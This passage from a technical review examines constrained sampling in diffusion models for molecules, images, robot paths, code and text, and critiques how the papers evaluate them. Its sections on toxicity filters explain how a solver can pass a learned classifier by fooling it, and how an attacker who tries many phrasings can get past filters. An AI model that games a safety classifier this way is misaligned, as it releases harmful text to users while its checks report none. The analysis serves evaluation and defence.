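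A search for the five flagged fragments can miss toxic molecules. Methanol contains none of them, but the body converts it into formaldehyde and then formic acid, which can cause blindness and death. NSD's rule for turning an aldehyde into an alcohol would even produce methanol if applied to formaldehyde. Toxicity depends on the dose, what the body turns a substance into and which proteins it binds to, and the fragment search measures none of these directly.

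The alerts also flag useful substances. Vanillin, the main flavour of vanilla, is an aldehyde, and the lung cancer drug erlotinib contains a triple bond. Removing such fragments can be a sensible first step in drug discovery, where a chemist has many candidates and limited time. But NSD's table doesn't show how many molecules trigger the other BRENK alerts or how many are poisonous.

### Letter counts and word positions

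In CDD's counting test, the model answers questions such as how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". The underlying masked diffusion model gave the wrong number 54.5% of the time, and CDD never did. Cardei and colleagues also trained two left-to-right models on such questions. GPT-2 was wrong 5.0% of the time, and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was wrong 9.1% of the time.

CDD gets its answer from an ordinary program that counts the letter, so anyone who can write that program already has the answer. The sampler then makes the token for that number the most likely one and lowers the probabilities of the other numbers. The result shows that the sampler reliably inserts a specified token, not that the model has become better at spelling or reasoning. The other models had no counting program, and a left-to-right model with one could insert the correct number when it reached that point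 in its answer.

The correction hardly affected the surrounding text. Perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to another language model, rose from 16.9 to 17.9. The model Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the fluency and coherence of the answers from 0 to 100, and the average rating fell from 61.2 to 60.4.

The second test requires a sentence with a certain word in a certain position, such as "mankind" as the third-to-last word. The masked model failed 97.5% of the time and even the trained version of Llama failed 93.6%, while CDD always succeeded. At each correction, a program finds the word in that position in the current draft, identifies its tokens, and makes the required token the most likely one there. It must find the position again each time because filling in other blanks can change the number of words.

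Here too the program supplies the word, but the model still has to write a sentence that fits it. The average coherence rating rose from 34.8 to 65.1, although perplexity worsened from 21.9 to 26.6. The higher rating suggests that the later denoising steps adapted the sentence to the inserted word. A comparison with sentences in which a program replaced the word after denoising had finished would have tested this more directly.

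An automaton could also enforce this rule, since its state would need to record only which of the last three words were "mankind" and how much of the current word matches it so far. The exact samplers for automata could therefore guarantee the word's position even if the decoder doesn't always take the most likely token.

### Porosity and falling objects

The *porosity* of a material image is the share of dark pixels, which represent damaged regions. Christopher and colleagues cut a single microscope image of an explosive, 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, into 64-by-64 patches for training. For a target porosity of 50%, only 7% of the training data came within five percentage points, so a model that only imitates the data will rarely reach the target. The repair changes only the pixels closest to the threshold.

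The other experiment uses six-frame videos of an object falling from rest. The data set contains 1,000 simulated examples, all with Earth's gravity, but the researchers ask for falls on the Moon and other planets. A program calculates the object's correct position in each frame from the equations of motion. If the object is elsewhere, the program paints over it in white and redraws it in the right place. The conditional model used for comparison receives two correct frames and infers the rest.

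The physics in the lunar videos comes from the equations, just as the letter count comes from a counter, and the model only has to draw the object where the program puts it. In the training videos, the object's starting positions are spread evenly across the frame, so most individual frames of a lunar fall resemble training frames. Only the distance the object moves between frames is new. The videos therefore aren't evidence that the model has learned about gravity, although Christopher and colleagues present them as generalisation beyond the training data. The method is still useful because an engineer who knows the equations can apply them without collecting new videos.

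### Correcting during sampling or afterwards

In both image experiments, repairing the image after the last sampling step meets the constraint as exactly as correcting it during sampling, and the timing affects only image quality. In path planning, by contrast, repairing the finished path fixed none of the failures.

The first version of the Projected Diffusion Models paper, *Projected Generative Diffusion Models for Constraint Satisfaction* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024), measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. Lower values are better.

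| Method | FID, falling object | FID, porosity |
|---|---|---|
| Correction during sampling | 26.5 | 213.9 |
| Repair after the last step | 52.5 | 297.1 |
| Conditioning alone | 22.5 | 214.2 |
| Conditioning, then repair | 53.0 | 254.7 |

Correcting during sampling works about as well as conditioning alone and much better than repairing at the end. Conditioning alone has the best FID for the falling object, but it never placed the object exactly in 100 runs.

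Repairing a patch after sampling can damage it. Suppose a finished patch has a porosity of 30% and the target is 50%. The program must darken about 819 of the 4,096 pixels, and it moves each one only just past the threshold. This leaves many mid-grey pixels that don't form realistic holes. When the repair happens during sampling, the next denoising steps can turn such pixels into proper holes or lighten some of them again before the next correction.

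If this explanation is right, smaller repairs should do less damage, and the porosity results are consistent with this. Conditioning first brings the image closer to the target, and the FID after repair is 254.7 instead of 297.1. For the falling object, conditioning first makes almost no difference to the FID (53.0 against 52.5). This also fits the explanation, because the program erases and redraws the whole object however small the error is.

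The table doesn't include the same model without any correction, so we can't tell from it whether correction during sampling lowers quality. FID is also an imperfect measure for the porosity task, because if it compares the outputs with ordinary training patches, images with unusual porosity worsen the score even when they are realistic. NSD's evaluation therefore adds three measurements of the shapes in the material, and on these the corrected images match real ones better than the conditional model's images do.

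FID values are not comparable across set-ups. Zampini and colleagues report an average FID of 10.8 for a conditional model on their version of the porosity task, compared with 214.2 in the table. In their comparison, Projected Diffusion Models had more than twice the FID of models that work on compressed images, so the choice of generator can matter at least as much as the timing of the correction.

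The advantage of early correction also depends on the denoiser's training objective. Christopher and colleagues repeated both experiments with a model trained on the variational lower bound instead of score matching. Corrections during sampling then gave an FID of 113.8 for the falling object and 388.2 for porosity. Both scores are worse than those from repairing only the final output of the original model, and the researchers describe the material images as not viable. They suggest that repeated projection suits a model trained to estimate the score, because the method treats sampling as gradient ascent.

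The experiment with human figures, whose lowest point has to touch the floor, suggests that meeting a constraint exactly can reduce image quality. Projected Diffusion Models met the rule exactly, with an FID of 0.71 (lower is better). PhysDiff, an earlier method that runs a physics simulator at some sampling steps, left errors in floor contact but reached 0.43 and 0.51 in its two best configurations.

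Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, are more critical of correction during sampling than the earlier papers from the same group. They write that correcting noisy samples can bias the sampling loop or go too far, and that constrained sampling often lowers quality. They attribute these problems to training the model without the corrections used during generation. Their method uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. It projects the predicted clean sample instead of the noisy one and includes this projection in training.

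Standard training penalises the squared distance between the prediction $\hat z$ and the real sample $z$. The new objective measures the distance after the projection:

$$\lVert \mathcal{P}_C(\hat z) - z \rVert^2$$

Suppose the feasible set is the horizontal axis and the real sample is at (0, 0). The predictions (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from it, so standard training penalises them equally. After projection, the first lands on the real sample, while the second stays at a distance of 1, so the new objective favours the first. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto report the best results so far on three benchmarks, including the generation of material images. But the developer has to train the model with the constraint in place, whereas correction during sampling works with an existing model.

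## Experiments with simulators, collision tests and program analysers

A program can change an image's porosity just by sorting the pixels. No procedure this simple is known for designing a material that deforms in a prescribed way, moving nine robots across a building without collisions, or writing code that both works and resists attack. A simulator, collision test or program analyser can detect failures, but the sampler has to search for an output that passes. In the experiments so far, this search usually raised the success rate greatly, but some outputs still failed.

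### A mechanical simulator in the loop

A *metamaterial* owes its mechanical properties mainly to its internal structure. Zampini and colleagues generated cellular structures to match a given stress–strain curve, which describes how strongly a material resists as it is compressed. They computed each structure's curve with Abaqus, an engineering simulator. As with their porosity images, they corrected the compressed code through the decoder, but Abaqus returns no gradient to pass back.

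A simulated response can also jump. Suppose a strut holds if it is at least 1 mm thick and buckles otherwise. At 0.90 mm, a slightly thicker strut still buckles, so the slope is zero and gives the solver no direction. Zampini and colleagues smooth out such jumps by adding random noise to the design $x$ ten times, simulating each version and averaging the results:

$$\bar\phi_\epsilon(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi\big(x + \epsilon\,\eta^{(m)}\big), \qquad M = 10$$

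Here $\phi$ is the simulator, $\eta^{(m)}$ is the random noise and $\epsilon$ sets its size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, a strut of 0.90 mm holds in 16% of perturbed versions and a strut of 0.91 mm in 18%. The expected average therefore rises with thickness, even though both unperturbed struts buckle.

For Gaussian noise, the same runs also give an estimate of the slope:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x+\epsilon\eta)\big] = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x+\epsilon\eta)\,\eta\big]$$

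The estimate weights each perturbation by the response it produced, so it points towards changes that raised the response. The first version of the paper omits this weighting. Its gradient formula is the difference between the average response and the target, which measures the error in the curve but does not specify which parts of the design to change.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. In the example, there is an 18% chance that all ten perturbed struts buckle, which would make the estimated slope zero. Ten perturbations also cover at most ten directions, while an image of a structure has thousands of pixels.

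The results were nevertheless much better than those of two models that had no access to the simulator during sampling:

| Method | Mean squared error against the target curve | Physically invalid shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional image model | 7.1 | 55% |
| Video diffusion model of Bastek and Kochmann | 6.4 | 20% |
| Correction with the simulator | 1.4 | 5% |

The errors are squared, so 1.4 instead of 6.4 means the typical deviation from the curve is about half as large. The method also did better than the other two on targets outside the range of the training data.

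The correction took five rounds of ten simulations, or about 50 runs per design. A fairer comparison would let the other models generate 50 designs each and use Abaqus to select the best one. Abaqus supplied both the corrections and the final measurements, so the errors reflect how well a design performs in the simulator, not how a manufactured sample would behave.

Zampini and colleagues write that further rounds can reduce the error to any chosen level, and they extend their guarantee for convex constraints to this experiment, but the constraint here is very unlikely to be convex. Shifting a repeating structure by half a period leaves its response unchanged, but averaging the original and shifted images gives a grey blur. The solver can also only approximate the final projection that the guarantee relies on, so the search may stall. In the experiment, one shape in twenty was still invalid.

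### Several robots in one space

Collision tests are easier to work with, because they have simple formulas with gradients. Christopher and colleagues require, for all pairs of robots $i$ and $i'$, all time steps $j$ and all obstacles $k$:

$$\lVert p_i^{\,j} - p_{i'}^{\,j}\rVert_2 \ge d_{\min}, \qquad \lVert p_i^{\,j} - o_k\rVert_2 \ge r_k$$

The position of robot $i$ at step $j$ is $p_i^{\,j}$, and $d_{\min}$ is the sum of the two robots' radii. Obstacle $k$ has centre $o_k$ and radius $r_k$. Nine robots form 36 pairs, so a plan with 100 time steps must satisfy 3,600 separation conditions, plus those for obstacles.

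Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion (NSD) handles these conditions with the augmented Lagrangian method, but local pushes may not produce a workable plan. Suppose two robots need to swap rooms through a doorway that fits only one at a time. The gradient pushes them apart at the time step when they collide, but one robot needs to wait, which changes its position at many other time steps.

On "practical" maps, with rooms, doors and narrow passages, NSD found collision-free plans in 100% of cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. Christopher and colleagues compared it with Motion Planning Diffusion, a single-robot method they adapted to several robots, and with MMD, which combines diffusion models with classical search. Both succeeded in 60% of cases with three robots, and MMD fell to 45% with nine. On a map of rooms, NSD succeeded every time with up to six robots and more than 95% of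 the time with nine, while the other two methods failed completely on the harder cases.

The researchers generated ten test cases per configuration. Ten pass/fail results can't produce a rate of 96% or 93%, so these figures presumably combine results from several maps. Even if all ten cases passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Christopher and colleagues first ran a conventional path-finding program on a simplified grid to make sure that each case had a solution, so NSD's failures with six and nine robots were failures to find solutions that existed. A robot system could also fall back on the conventional program's plan whenever the diffusion model finds none.

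A plan can pass the test and still lead to a collision. The test checks positions only at separate time steps, so two robots that swap places between steps are far enough apart at both checks but collide in between. A speed limit reduces this risk by capping how far a robot can move between checks. *DiRecT* (2026) imposes speed limits and collision avoidance as hard constraints, using a diffusion model trained on single-robot paths. As printed, NSD's obstacle condition also leaves out the robot's radius. Unless $r_k$ already includes it, a robot whose centre is just outside an obstacle passes the test with almost half of its body inside.

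### What control barrier functions promise

A collision test judges a complete path, whereas a *control barrier function* gives a condition for each move. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is zero or positive in every safe state, such as the distance to the nearest wall. In discrete time, each move has to satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a robot 1 m from a wall must be at least 0.5 m away after the next move and at least 0.25 m away after the move after that. It can keep approaching the wall but never cross it. If the robot starts in a safe state and every move satisfies the condition, it stays safe.

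This guarantee holds only if some permitted move always satisfies the condition. Distance alone does not ensure this for anything with momentum. A car 2 m from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s will hit it in about a tenth of a second, whatever the driver does. For a car, the margin has to account for speed, for example by subtracting the braking distance. The guarantee also requires the model to predict the next state correctly.

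*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) uses barrier functions for groups of robots. It simulates the robots' motion during sampling and projects the controls inside each simulation, so that the paths obey both the equations of motion and the collision rules. The paper argues that repairing finished paths takes too much computation when many robots share a crowded space.

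Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) note in *D-SafeMPC* that such repairs can also fail, because a poor path from the diffusion model can prevent a controller from finding a safe solution. Their controller therefore refines the path at every denoising step, and barrier functions steer the sampling. In four simulated settings, three with moving obstacles, their method was safer and succeeded more often than earlier methods. They also tested it on a physical robot arm.

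These methods need to know how a control changes the robot's state. In *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026) assume only a simulator that returns the next state, without a gradient. They stop the diffusion model partway, around when it has settled on a general route, and use its estimate of the controls as the centre of a Gaussian. An evolution strategy then draws a batch of control sequences, simulates each one, ranks the results and moves the distribution towards the best. The ranking combines a heavy penalty for breaking the barrier condition with smaller ones for missing the goal, using abrupt controls and straying from the diffusion model's estimate.

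Safety is therefore only a penalty, and the search can return an unsafe plan if it finds nothing better. Liu and colleagues prove that the plan is safe if the total error from approximation and incomplete search is at most

$$\frac{\vartheta\,\varrho^2}{2K^2}$$

Here $\varrho$ is the slack with which the ideal plan satisfies the barrier condition, $K$ limits how strongly a change in the plan can affect that condition, and $\vartheta$ measures how quickly the score worsens away from the ideal plan. The theorem assumes that the ideal plan is already safe with some slack, and halving that slack reduces the permitted error to a quarter. $K$ is large for long plans if errors grow over time. For example, if each step can magnify an error by 10%, the error can be 21 times as large after 32 steps. For a true black box, both $K$ and $\vartheta$ may be unknown.

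In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without any part of its body rising above 1.8 m. It broke this rule 6.8% of the time with Diffuser, an ordinary diffusion planner, and 12.4% of the time with SafeDiffuser, which applies barrier conditions to the denoising process. With the method of Liu and colleagues, it never broke the rule but travelled slightly less far, 8.6 m compared with 9.4 m with Diffuser. Stopping the diffusion model partway and skipping the evolutionary search gave a violation rate of 13.2%, so the improvement came from the search.

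SafeDiffuser's maze results show the risk of relying on a theorem alone. In the medium maze, all three versions passed through walls, by 5 to 13 cm on average at the worst point, while plain Diffuser stayed 20 cm clear. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conditions that act on very noisy early samples and trap points of the path in unreasonable places. Their own method kept an average clearance of 28 cm. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method and use only five random seeds.

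The maze test also replaces each wall with a rounded shape. If that shape is exactly as wide as a 1 m square block, it leaves a gap of about 11 cm at the corners, where a path can touch the real wall and still pass the test.

### Repairing code during generation

For code, Shao and colleagues use Constrained Diffusion for Code (CDC), which works with masked diffusion models and needs no retraining of them. A correction has four steps:

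1. The denoiser predicts every token, and the most likely ones form a draft of the whole program.
2. A surrogate or a *static analyser*, a tool that looks for faults in code without running it, evaluates the draft, and CDC identifies the tokens responsible for a fault.
3. CDC changes the probabilities of these tokens or turns them back into blanks.
4. The sampling loop continues and fills the blanks again.

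Passing a set of tests is all or nothing, so CDC uses a surrogate to make programs work as intended. Shao and colleagues trained a small language model on 59,000 programs to predict the share of tests that a program passes, counting programs that don't compile as zero. The gradient of this prediction shows which tokens affect it most. CDC ranks tokens by combining this information with the denoiser's uncertainty, then selects the top tokens and the line, expression or block around them, because replacing isolated tokens could break the syntax.

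An augmented Lagrangian solver then shifts the probabilities. It measures distance as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,x)$, the reverse of the order in Constrained Discrete Diffusion, which keeps the distance finite when a token is removed completely. For example, removing the first token from the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives a distance of $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. Shifting probabilities can't change tokens that the masked model has already filled in, so if a nearly complete draft still fails, CDC blanks out the selected passage.

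CDC uses a static analyser to find security flaws. For example, a draft might build a database query by joining user input to a piece of text, which would let an attacker insert commands. The analyser replaces any remaining blanks with placeholder names so that it can parse the draft. It then follows the input to the query and reports a flaw if no step cleans it on the way. CDC blanks out the unsafe code and writes a hint into a reserved part of the prompt, such as an instruction to keep the query and the input separate. If the draft lacks something, such as a length check, there is no token to replace, so CDC inserts new blanks. Inserting 8 to 12 blanks worked best, and inserting more than 16 made programs less likely to work.

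Shao and colleagues tested CDC with Dream-Coder 7B. HumanEval-X C++ and MBPP-C++ consist of programming tasks with tests. In CWEval and LLMSecEval+, a program has to pass both functional and security tests. The last column shows results for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a left-to-right model that gets a second attempt, with feedback, if its first program fails.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Dream-Coder alone | With CDC | DeepSeek-Coder with a retry |
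|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X C++ | 164 | 34.1% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| MBPP-C++ | 397 | 27.7% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| CWEval | 108 | 12.0% | 34.3% | 39.8% |
| LLMSecEval+ | 150 | 14.7% | 24.7% | 26.0% |

CDC roughly doubles or triples the success rate on three of the four benchmarks, but more than a third of the programs still fail on each. A left-to-right model with a retry does about as well or better, although it typically rewrites the whole program. On CWEval, the median correction changed 12 tokens with CDC and 113 with a retry.

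Correct syntax alone would not have produced these gains. Grammar-constrained decoding lowered Dream-Coder's score on MBPP-C++ from 27.7% to 25.7%.

Whether CDC works better than generating ten programs without correction and keeping one that passes depends on the model. With Dream-Coder, ten uncorrected attempts would solve 55.5% of the HumanEval-X tasks, fewer than CDC solves in a single attempt. With Dream 7B, a general-purpose model, ten uncorrected attempts solve 51.8% of the tasks, while one corrected attempt solves 20.7%.

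The quality of the feedback matters a great deal. On HumanEval-X, shifting probabilities alone raised Dream-Coder's score from 34.1% to 40.2%, and blanking out passages alone raised it to 50.6%. Editing random places brought no improvement. With a surrogate that had not been trained on test results, the score was 8.5 percentage points lower than with no correction. The trained surrogate's ranking of programs had a correlation of 0.85 with the real test results.

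CDC can also run the actual tests on a nearly finished draft before deciding whether to blank out a passage. The paper doesn't make clear whether the benchmark runs did this. If they did, part of the gain over the uncorrected model comes from access to the tests.

### What a static analyser misses

CDC's security gains vary widely by programming language. On CWEval, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose from 24% to 72% for Python but only from 0% to 5%, or one task out of twenty, for C.

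A program can also be secure because it does very little. On LLMSecEval+, the share of secure programs rose from 54.7% to 80.7%, but the share that were both secure and functional rose only from 14.7% to 24.7%. The share that were secure but did not work therefore grew from 40% to 56%.

CDC takes its rules from three public analysers, CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. Using Bandit or Semgrep directly raised the share of secure programs on LLMSecEval+ to only 62.7%, and CodeQL timed out. CDC's adapted version probably does better because it can parse unfinished programs.

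The analyser can still miss flaws, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. It looks for known dangerous operations and follows data only within a single function and for a limited distance. It also stops at any cleaning step it recognises, so if a rule accepts a step that doesn't protect against the attack in question, the analyser doesn't report the flaw. It can also miss flaws that involve no dangerous operation, such as a web service that lets every logged-in user open other people's files.

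The analyser can also raise false alarms because, to catch flaws early, it flags some suspicious patterns without tracing where the data come from. For example, it might flag a system command built entirely from fixed, harmless text. Shao and colleagues expect such errors mainly to waste time, but regenerating correct code can also break it. On CWEval, CDC broke none of the programs that were already functional and secure, but this is weak evidence because the uncorrected model solved only about 13 of the 108 tasks.

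The benchmarks measure security by running the finished programs, so they can expose flaws the analyser missed. With CDC, 58.3% of the CWEval programs failed these security tests. The results don't separate flaws the analyser missed from those it reported but the model failed to fix. CDC limits the number of corrections and has no final check that withholds a failing program, though rerunning the analyser as that check would still miss some flaws.

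## Experiments with learned filters for toxicity and copyrighted characters

No one can write an exact test for whether a sentence is insulting or a drawing looks too much like Mickey Mouse, so researchers use a learned classifier as the filter. The solver changes the sample until the classifier's score falls below a threshold. Unlike a collision formula, the classifier is sometimes wrong, even about samples that score far from the threshold, so a sample can pass the filter and still be insulting or too close to the character.

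### Toxicity as a constraint

Cardei and colleagues tested Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD) on openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text fragments from the web. They left out garbled openings and chose ones with a toxicity score above 0.5, which tend to lead to toxic continuations. A masked diffusion model with 110 million parameters generated 1,000 samples of 100 tokens each.

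The surrogate, GPT-Neo, has 1.3 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the generator. Its training data are comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released for a competition. The researchers merged the comments' several labels, such as "severe toxic" and "insult", into a single label, toxic or non-toxic.

Strictly speaking, the threshold controls the permitted probability that a text is toxic, although Christopher and colleagues, who report the same experiment, write that it controls the permitted degree of toxicity. A two-class classifier estimates how likely a text is to carry the label "toxic", so a mild swear word can score 0.9 and a politely worded death threat 0.2. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the filter flag more texts, but doesn't necessarily remove the worst ones first.

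With a learned filter, a developer can choose the threshold at generation time, so a children's app and a tool for crime writers could use the same generator with different settings. The generator needs no retraining, and the developer can replace the classifier when a better one appears. A classifier can also catch insults that contain no banned word, which an automaton with a word list would miss.

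### Results on toxic prompts

The table shows the percentage of continuations that scored above each threshold, followed by two measures of quality. The first is perplexity under GPT-2 XL (lower is better), and the second is coherence, which the language model Gemma 3 rated from 0 to 100.

| Model | Above 0.25 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 | Perplexity, mean (median) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
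| GPT-2 | 33.2 | 21.6 | 13.1 | 18.8 (18.0) | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 46.4 (34.1) | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE | 30.6 | 19.6 | 11.7 | 81.8 (19.2) | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.9 | 27.8 | 23.1 | 15.7 (14.6) | 57.1 |
| Masked diffusion | 32.1 | 23.2 | 17.2 | 46.7 (39.8) | 20.0 |
| CDD, threshold 0.75 | – | – | 0 | 54.9 (43.5) | 20.9 |
| CDD, threshold 0.50 | – | 0 | 0 | 59.4 (44.2) | 20.3 |
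| CDD, threshold 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.6 (45.4) | 20.2 |

PPLM and FUDGE are older methods for steering a left-to-right model. Before each token, PPLM takes a few gradient steps on GPT-2's internal activations to lower the toxicity score from a small classifier. FUDGE trains a small network to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will be toxic, and adjusts the next token's probabilities accordingly. The FUDGE row shows the strongest of nine settings.

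PPLM cuts violations by roughly half or more, but GPT-2's coherence falls from 42.7 to 18.9. FUDGE changes little. CDD removes every violation at every threshold and leaves its coherence rating unchanged.

That last result is weaker than it looks. The masked model's rating started at only 20, so the text had little coherence to lose. Cardei and colleagues describe the change as an increase, but at the strictest threshold it is 0.14 points. When they varied the solver's settings on a fixed set of 200 samples, the average rating ranged from 18.6 to 20.6, so a difference this small is probably noise.

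Perplexity worsens more clearly. At the strictest threshold, the mean rises by about a third and the median by about a seventh, which suggests that the correction leaves most texts nearly intact and damages a minority. Only 32.1% of the uncorrected continuations failed at this threshold. If the correction did not affect the others, the average perplexity of the failing texts rose by about 46 points, or roughly doubled. Cardei and colleagues nevertheless state in the abstract of the published version that CDD preserves fluency.

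The table omits the simplest alternative, which is to score each continuation with GPT-Neo and draw another if it fails. About 68% of the masked model's continuations already pass at 0.25, so this would take about 1.5 attempts on average. If attempts were independent, ten in a row would fail about once in 86,000 cases. Some openings surely provoke toxic text far more often than others and would need more attempts. But the released texts would also have a violation rate of zero and follow the constrained distribution for each opening.

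### The same classifier guides and judges

Christopher and colleagues state in an appendix that "the constraint is assessed with respect to this learned metric", meaning the GPT-Neo score. The CDD paper likewise describes the objective as meeting a threshold "based on a surrogate model". *Constrained Discrete Diffusion for Language, Chemistry, and Code*, a page on CDD co-author Ferdinando Fioretto's website, mentions only "a classifier". Neither paper names a second toxicity classifier or any human raters, and Gemma 3 rated only fluency and coherence.

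The zeros therefore show that the solver reached its own target, but they don't measure how many continuations a reader would find toxic. They are good evidence that the optimisation works on a constraint with no convex structure and no formula, which the convergence theorems don't cover.

This also makes the comparison with PPLM and FUDGE uneven. Those methods steered with their own classifiers, trained on the same Jigsaw comments, whereas CDD lowered the score of the model that defined a violation. A fairer test would give every method the same classifier and use a different one to count violations. Perspective, the Jigsaw service that produced the toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts, would have been an obvious choice for the counting.

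FUDGE's results hint that an improvement under one classifier might carry over poorly to another. As its guidance strength rose ninefold, the share of texts scoring above 0.25 stayed between 30.6% and 33.5%, with no steady trend. Alternatively, the guidance may have left most texts unchanged, since the median perplexity hardly changed either.

For GPT-2, Christopher and colleagues report violation rates of 36.3%, 23.8% and 16.2%, each two to three percentage points higher than in the table. Two separate batches of 1,000 texts could differ by that much. The two papers' figures for the masked model and the corrected texts are almost identical.

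### How a solver finds a classifier's errors

A program that uses a classifier to discard failing samples releases a misjudged text only as often as the generator happens to produce one. A solver using the same classifier starts from a flagged text and searches for a nearby one that passes.

Suppose 30% of a model's texts are toxic, and the classifier flags 90% of the toxic texts and 5% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 texts, 30 toxic and 665 harmless ones pass. If a program discards the flagged texts, 4.3% of the texts it releases are toxic.

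A solver could instead correct the flagged texts. If half of the 270 toxic ones become harmless and the other half become toxic in a way the classifier misses, 165 of the 1,000 released texts are toxic, or 16.5%. The measured violation rate is still zero, as it is with discarding. If every correction removed the toxicity, the share would be 3%. Correcting can therefore do better or worse than discarding, depending on how many of the corrected texts are actually harmless.

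CDD's projection searches for the smallest change to the model's probabilities that brings the score below the threshold, whether or not the change makes the text less toxic. After a hostile opening, the most probable alternative to an insulting word may well be another insult. If that word was rare in the classifier's training data, the substitution can be enough to pass, and it requires a smaller change than making the sentence friendly.

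Unfinished samples add to the problem. Zampini and colleagues object in the first version of their paper that *training-free guidance* steers a diffusion model with classifiers trained only on clean data, which give inaccurate gradients at high noise levels. Christopher and colleagues give the same reason for that approach's weak results, but their own toxicity classifier was also trained on finished comments. In the first steps, a masked model's draft consists mostly of guesses and does not resemble any comment in the Jigsaw data, but the classifier still returns a score and a gradient for it.

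Cardei and colleagues tried starting the corrections partway through the sampling loop, and also tried correcting less often. Every sample still met the toxicity threshold, so the solver can push almost any draft below it, even late in the loop. This may be because a few word changes usually remove the toxicity or because the classifier is easy to fool, and the classifier's own score isn't enough to tell which.

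### Texts that a toxicity classifier misjudges

Some errors are predictable from the training data. People often mention a group to attack it, so a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw found that its early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay woman". Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than others, partly because the people who labelled the training data had done the same.

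Inside a sampling loop, such an error makes the solver rewrite the harmless sentence until the score drops, and the easiest way to lower the score may be to delete the mention of the group. A generator could then have a violation rate of zero but rarely produce text about gay people. Neither the violation rate nor the average coherence rating would reveal this.

Classifiers also miss hostility expressed without hostile words. A list of insults would not catch "They should all go back to where they came from." Thomas Hartvigsen, a co-author of CDD, earlier led work on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of implicit and adversarial hate speech. Cardei and colleagues cite ToxiGen but did not use it to test their classifier or outputs.

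Context is an even harder problem, because each text in this experiment continues an opening that already scores as toxic. If GPT-Neo rates only the continuation, it may miss the problem with "and most people here would agree", which is harmless on its own but endorses the opening. If it also rates the opening, the solver has to offset words it can't change, perhaps by adding bland text. Either way, a human judge would need to read both parts together.

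### What zero failures in 1,000 can show

Suppose each output fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 outputs, this gives 0.3%. A service that generates a million texts a day could still release up to 3,000 that fail.

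The bound is looser for the texts that needed correction, which are the cases that matter most. At a threshold of 0.25, about 321 of the 1,000 continuations would have failed without correction, which gives a bound of 0.9% for those texts. At 0.75, about 172 would have failed, and the bound is 1.7%. The 36 combinations of solver settings share the same 200 samples, so they don't add 7,200 independent trials.

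All of these bounds apply only to randomly drawn prompts like those in the test. Cardei and colleagues argue that malicious prompts can get around filters that act after generation, but their experiment uses fragments of ordinary web text as prompts and includes no attacker. An attacker who tries a thousand phrasings and keeps the one that works isn't sampling at random, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

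The calculation also covers only the solver's failures, not the classifier's. Withholding every text that fails a final GPT-Neo check would guarantee a measured rate of zero, but it would not correct the classifier's errors. To bound those errors, people would have to read the outputs. If careful readers found nothing toxic in 300 randomly chosen continuations, the true rate would be below 1% at 95% confidence, at least by those readers' standards.

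### A surrogate with a separate judge

In their experiment on synthetic accessibility (how easy a molecule is to make), Cardei and colleagues did use a separate scorer to count violations. They took the gradients from a surrogate model, GPT-2 fine-tuned on QM9 to imitate RDKit's score.

Across four runs with thresholds from 3.0 (strictest) to 4.5, CDD produced 3,090 valid molecules, and again none exceeded its limit. This is stronger evidence than the toxicity result, because a molecule that merely fooled the surrogate would have counted as a violation.

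The percentages count only valid molecules, though, and at the strictest threshold CDD produced 353 of these, compared with 895 for the unguided uniform model. The surrogate is a language model that returns a score for any string, including strings that describe no molecule. When the threshold is very low, the solver might therefore end at a string that the surrogate scores as easy to make but RDKit can't parse. The violation rate excludes such strings, even though they are errors of the surrogate. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. At thresholds of 4.0 and 4.5, which are easier to meet, CDD produced 936 and 938 valid molecules, slightly more than the unguided model.

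Counting the valid molecules that meet the threshold is more informative. The next table gives these counts, calculated from the reported totals and violation rates.

| Threshold | Uniform model, unguided | Left-to-right model with FUDGE | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95 | 822 | 353 |
| 3.5 | 107 | 834 | 863 |
| 4.0 | 375 | 836 | 936 |
| 4.5 | 557 | 840 | 938 |

CDD yields almost four times as many acceptable molecules at a threshold of 3.0, and eight times as many at 3.5, as generating with the same kind of model and discarding the failures. Optimisation has its clearest advantage over repeated sampling here, because only about one in ten of the unguided model's valid molecules passes these two thresholds.

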